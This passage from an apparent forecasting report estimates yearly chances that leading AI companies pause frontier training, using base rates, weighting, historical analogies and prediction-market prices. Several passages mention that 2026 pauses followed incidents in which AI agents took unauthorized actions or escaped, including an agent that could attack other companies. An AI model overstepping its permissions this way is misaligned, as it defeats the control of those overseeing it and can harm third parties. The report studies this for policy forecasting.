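|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any training pause, 2023–25 | 0 of 9 | 9% | 5% | Under 1% to 31% |
| Any training pause, 2023–26 | 2 of 12 | 21% | 19% | 5–45% |
| Only a pause of all large training runs, 2023–26 | 0 of 12 | 7% | 4% | Under 1% to 25% |
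| The same, if one of the 2026 pauses qualifies | 1 of 12 | 14% | 12% | 2–36% |

Two of the 2026 pauses come close to the stricter standard. In September, OpenAI delayed training of its most powerful models, according to Lotz. OpenAI described this as a pause of "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use". If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, OpenAI stopped all training of those models and the pause probably qualifies. If it also applies to training, pretraining could have continued, because models do not use tools during it. Anthropic's November delay postponed its next large pretraining run but not its other research. Leaving both out is defensible, but counting either one doubles or triples the estimate.

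### Why twelve company-years are fewer than they look

The formulas assume that company-years are independent, like coin tosses, but AI companies influence one another too much for that. They use similar methods, hire from the same pool of researchers and watch each other's announcements. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both blamed their reinforcement learning environments for their agents' behaviour, as Nolan reported. Anthropic disclosed its pause two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its own, when such an announcement had become less embarrassing.

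If each of the three companies independently has a 21 percent chance of pausing next year, the chance that at least one pauses is about 50 percent. Treating each calendar year as a single test instead gives one year with a pause out of four, for which Laplace's rule gives 2 in 6, or 33 percent. The true chance is probably between these figures, since the companies share some causes of a pause but not all of them.

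The rate also seems to have changed. If the two company-years with a pause had fallen at random among the twelve, the chance of both being in 2026 would have been 1 in 22. AI agents that could attack other companies barely existed in 2023, so the earlier years may be a poor guide to 2027. In 2026 alone, two of the three companies paused, which gives a rate of 60 percent under Laplace's rule, with an interval of 19 to 93 percent. Forecasters can use all twelve company-years, some of which are out of date, or only the three from 2026, which was an unusual year.

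Company statements did not help much with this forecast. Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

### The chance of halting at a trigger

Companies that halt at the same yearly rate can differ greatly in how willing they are to stop. Suppose one company reaches its trigger for halting once every four years and always halts, while another reaches it every year and halts a quarter of the time. Both halt in 25 percent of years, but only the first company's promise to stop is reliable.

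For AI, the chance of a short halt after an incident looks much higher than the yearly rate. OpenAI's two pauses and Anthropic's summer pause all followed incidents. If these were the only three incidents, Laplace's rule gives 80 percent, with an interval of 40 to 99 percent. The true figure is likely lower, because incidents that led to a pause receive more attention than those after which training continued.

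These cases were also easy tests of whether a company will halt, because each company could identify a security problem, fix it and resume within weeks. A company that could not show that its next model was safe, for example, would have no obvious fix and would have to expect a much longer halt. A high rate of halting after agents escape therefore does not show that a company would halt in that kind of situation.

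Anthropic's November delay, which followed no incident, belongs in the yearly count but cannot help to estimate how a company responds to a trigger.

### Correcting for missing refusals

Sources record halts more often than refusals, so the recorded cases overstate the rate of halting. Suppose a list contains 8 halts and 12 refusals, a rate of 40 percent. If a refusal is only a quarter as likely as a halt to be recorded, the 12 refusals represent 48 actual refusals. The corrected rate is 8 in 56, or 14 percent.

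The correction is easiest to apply to other cases as a ratio of halts to refusals. It multiplies the refusals by four, so 8 halts to 12 refusals becomes 8 to 48. For central products, 1 halt to 4 refusals becomes 1 to 16, a halt rate of about 6 percent.

Nobody knows the right multiplier, but complaints about cars give some evidence. When the American regulator opened an investigation, the manufacturer had received about five times as many complaints as the regulator. Complaints are different from a company's internal decisions, but given this ratio, a multiplier of four for those decisions does not look extreme.

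Some halts go unrecorded too. If sources omit half the halts as well as three quarters of the refusals, the example becomes 16 halts and 48 refusals, a halt rate of 25 percent. The correction depends only on how much more likely a halt is to be recorded than a refusal.

The correction does not suit every class. The two American regulators list companies that did not recall a product alongside those that did, so multiplying the refusals in those rows would overcorrect. The yearly AI count probably misses pauses rather than refusals, because a company can postpone a training run without telling anyone. The zero for Google DeepMind means only that it is not known to have paused.

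### Weighting cases by similarity

A forecaster can give dissimilar cases less weight instead of discarding them. The weighted rate is the total weight of the halts divided by the total weight of all the cases.

Of the seventeen decisions that have a similarity score, nine were halts, or 53 percent. When each decision is weighted by its overall score, halts account for 21.5 of the 41.5 points, or 52 percent. The rate barely changes because the halts and the refusals resemble an AI pause about equally on average.

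Weighting by a single feature can change the rate much more. If a decision gets a weight of 1 when the product was central to revenue, one half when it was partly central, and 0 otherwise, halts make up 2.5 of the total weight of 7, or 36 percent. If only central products are counted, one decision in five was a halt, or 20 percent.

These percentages are not base rates, since the seventeen decisions were chosen for being well documented. But the fall from 53 to 20 percent gives a way to adjust a rate from a better sample. Of the 56 drugs that proved to have serious safety problems, 29 percent left the market. Multiplying that rate by 20/53 gives about 11 percent for a product on which the company depends. This assumes that most of the 56 drugs were not central to their makers, and that dependence reduces the rate as much for drugs as for leaded petrol or aircraft. Both could be wrong, so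 11 percent is the rough middle of a wide range.

Weighting also loses information. A common measure of the effective number of cases is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the one-feature example this is 49/6, so the nine decisions with any weight are worth about eight equally weighted ones. Steeper weights put more emphasis on the most relevant cases but reduce the effective number.

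### How the rate falls with length

None of the four AI training pauses in 2026 has reached six months. Three lasted, or are planned to last, at least two weeks, and only the November delay is known to be as long as six weeks. If we include the research halts of 1974 and 2012, two of the six halts lasted at least six months, and one of those lasted about a year.

Laplace's rule is of little use here because it gives the next pause the same chance of lasting six months as of lasting six years. None of the four AI cases reached either length, so the rule gives 17 percent for both.

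A forecaster has to assume how quickly the chance of a pause falls as the required length grows. The next table starts with a 20 percent yearly chance that a company pauses some training for at least two weeks. In one column, the chance halves each time the required length doubles, which roughly fits the AI pauses. In the other, it halves each time the length quadruples, which fits the six halts better.

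| Minimum length | Halves with each doubling | Halves with each quadrupling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 20% | 20% |
| 6 weeks | 7% | 12% |
| 6 months | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 year | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| 2 years | 0.4% | 2.8% |

The faster decline is more plausible for a company acting alone, since it loses more customers the longer it waits. The biologists and influenza researchers had no customers to lose. But pauses sometimes last longer than planned, as the influenza researchers' pause did while they waited for governments. The same might happen to an AI company that made resuming work depend on outside approval.

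The table covers pauses of any breadth. A halt to all frontier training would be rarer than the table shows, whatever its length, because OpenAI and Anthropic kept most of their other research going during each pause.

The length of a pause is also a poor measure of how much it slows AI. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that if this rule applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the arrival of AI that can do all AI research by about two months, and of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A company that adopted the waiting period would never appear to have paused for long, but on these estimates it would slow progress far more than Anthropic's six-week delay did.

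### What forecasters expected

Forecasting sites have asked about AI pauses since at least 2023. Their wording differs so much that the answers cannot be compared directly.

Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) asked whether one of the three would announce before 2026 that it was pausing "all training runs above a certain size" for safety reasons. At one point, 85 forecasters put the chance at 2.5 percent. Later, 133 forecasters put it at 0.1 percent. Traders on Manifold, where people bet with play money, at one point gave 12 percent on a copy of the question, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*. The copy adds that "the length of the pause does not matter".

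No company is known to have made such an announcement before the deadline, so the low forecasts were right. One correct forecast is weak evidence of skill, though, because a forecaster who said 12 percent also expected no announcement. The forecast may also have fallen to 0.1 percent partly because the deadline was approaching, rather than because forecasters had changed their view of the companies. OpenAI's September pause came less than nine months after the deadline and might have satisfied the same wording.

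Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money, set a much lower bar for what counts as a pause. The terms in its *AIPAUSE* require only that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind has paused "development or training on any model", or any other AI research, for safety reasons. The market opened in December 2024 and covers pauses before 2027. One trader called the question weird because companies "routinely pause development", according to a copy of the market page in Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market*. If those routine pauses count, the answer was almost certain to be yes.

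Even so, the price was still low, at 10 percent on 3 June 2026, according to ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026). Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* shows 13 percent on an unknown date. OpenAI announced its two-week pause about eleven weeks after 3 June, as Forlini reported.

That announcement seems to meet Kalshi's terms, which accept statements by the companies as well as reporting by The New York Times. The shorter rules on the market page mention only the Times. It is unclear how or when Kalshi settled the contract.

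A simple base rate would have done at least as well as the June price of 10 percent. The estimates from 2023–25 gave each company a 5 to 9 percent chance of pausing per year, which implies an 11 to 20 percent chance that at least one of four companies would pause in the remaining 212 days. That range is somewhat too high because it treats the companies as independent. The June price was close to the low end of the range, so it was not unreasonable, and one pause does not prove the traders wrong, because events priced at 10 percent should happen one time in ten.

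The market was also very small. ClearMarket counted about $5,000 in total trades, while Kalshi's page had shown $27,258 in February, so the two probably measure volume differently. At either volume, a few people could have set the price, and few experts would have found it worth their time to correct it.

By October traders expected far more. Traders on Polymarket, another prediction market, put the chance that Anthropic would pause training by the end of the month at 40 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). The post is dated 10 October, three weeks before the end of the month. A 40 percent chance every three weeks would mean almost nine pauses a year by one company.

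Anthropic's next known pause was the November delay to pretraining. The traders may therefore have been right that another pause was coming but wrong about the date. They may also have overreacted to OpenAI's second pause, which had ended nine days before the post. Judging how wrong they were would require the market's exact rules and settlement.

Forecasts of joint action have been lower. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) gave a joint commitment before 2026 to constrain AI capabilities a 10 percent chance at one point and 0.5 percent later. On a question listed beside *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, traders gave a 5 percent chance that an international pause on large training runs would be in effect on 1 January 2028. Both questions appeared before the leaders of four AI companies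 endorsed slower development in September 2026, so the forecasts may now be too low.

### A range for each kind of halt

The ranges below are this report's own estimates, based on the counts above and on judgement. They are wider than a formula alone would give, to allow for coding errors and missing cases. The trigger column assumes that a company has found strong evidence of danger that would justify the kind of halt in that row.

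| Kind of halt | Chance in a year | Chance once there is a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Short and partial: one leading company pauses some training for days or weeks | 20–60% | 40–90% |
| Long and unilateral: one leading company stops all frontier training for at least six months while its rivals continue | 0.5–4% | 5–30% |
| Joint: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stop frontier training for at least six months by agreement, without a law | 1–5% | 10–45% |

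The bottom of the yearly range for a short, partial halt comes from weighting all twelve company-years since 2023 equally, and the top comes from assuming that 2027 will resemble 2026. Both ends also depend on agents continuing to cause incidents and companies continuing to disclose their pauses. The range fits OpenAI and Anthropic better than Google DeepMind, which has no known training pause and probably belongs near the bottom. The trigger range comes from the three pauses after incidents in 2026. Its top is below the statistical interval's upper limit of 99 percent because some incidents probably led to no pause.

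The yearly range for a long, unilateral halt is based on the 1.5 to 5.5 percent in the table of lengths. That figure includes partial pauses, so the range assumes that between a third and two thirds of six-month pauses would cover all frontier training, a fraction that no case directly supports. The trigger range runs from about 6 percent, the rate for central products after correcting for missing refusals, to 29 percent, the uncorrected Laplace estimate. The adjusted drug figure of 11 percent falls between them. Together, the yearly and trigger ranges imply that a company would find such strong evidence of danger about once in ten years. If it found such evidence every two or three years, the yearly chance of a halt would be several times higher.

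Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely at all. That condition is demanding, because a company can think its own work is dangerous and still prefer to continue. For example, a commenter replying to StanislavKrym supposes that Anthropic expects things to go well about 80 percent of the time if it builds the technology quickly and 60 percent of the time if a rival does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome. On this reasoning, new evidence of danger would not make Anthropic stop if it lowered both estimates equally. This is a reason to prefer the lower half of the trigger range.

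A joint halt removes much of the cost of stopping, because no participant loses customers to the others. But it requires three companies to accept the same evidence at the same time, and they would still worry about Chinese developers and SpaceXAI. The low end of the trigger range comes from the strict coding of calls to scientists, and the high end comes from the main coding. Using those calls assumes that protection from rivals roughly makes up for AI companies having products to sell when the scientists had none. The yearly range assumes that evidence strong enough to persuade all three companies would appear about once in ten years. Its high end matches the 5 percent chance that traders gave an international pause, though their question also covered a halt imposed by governments.
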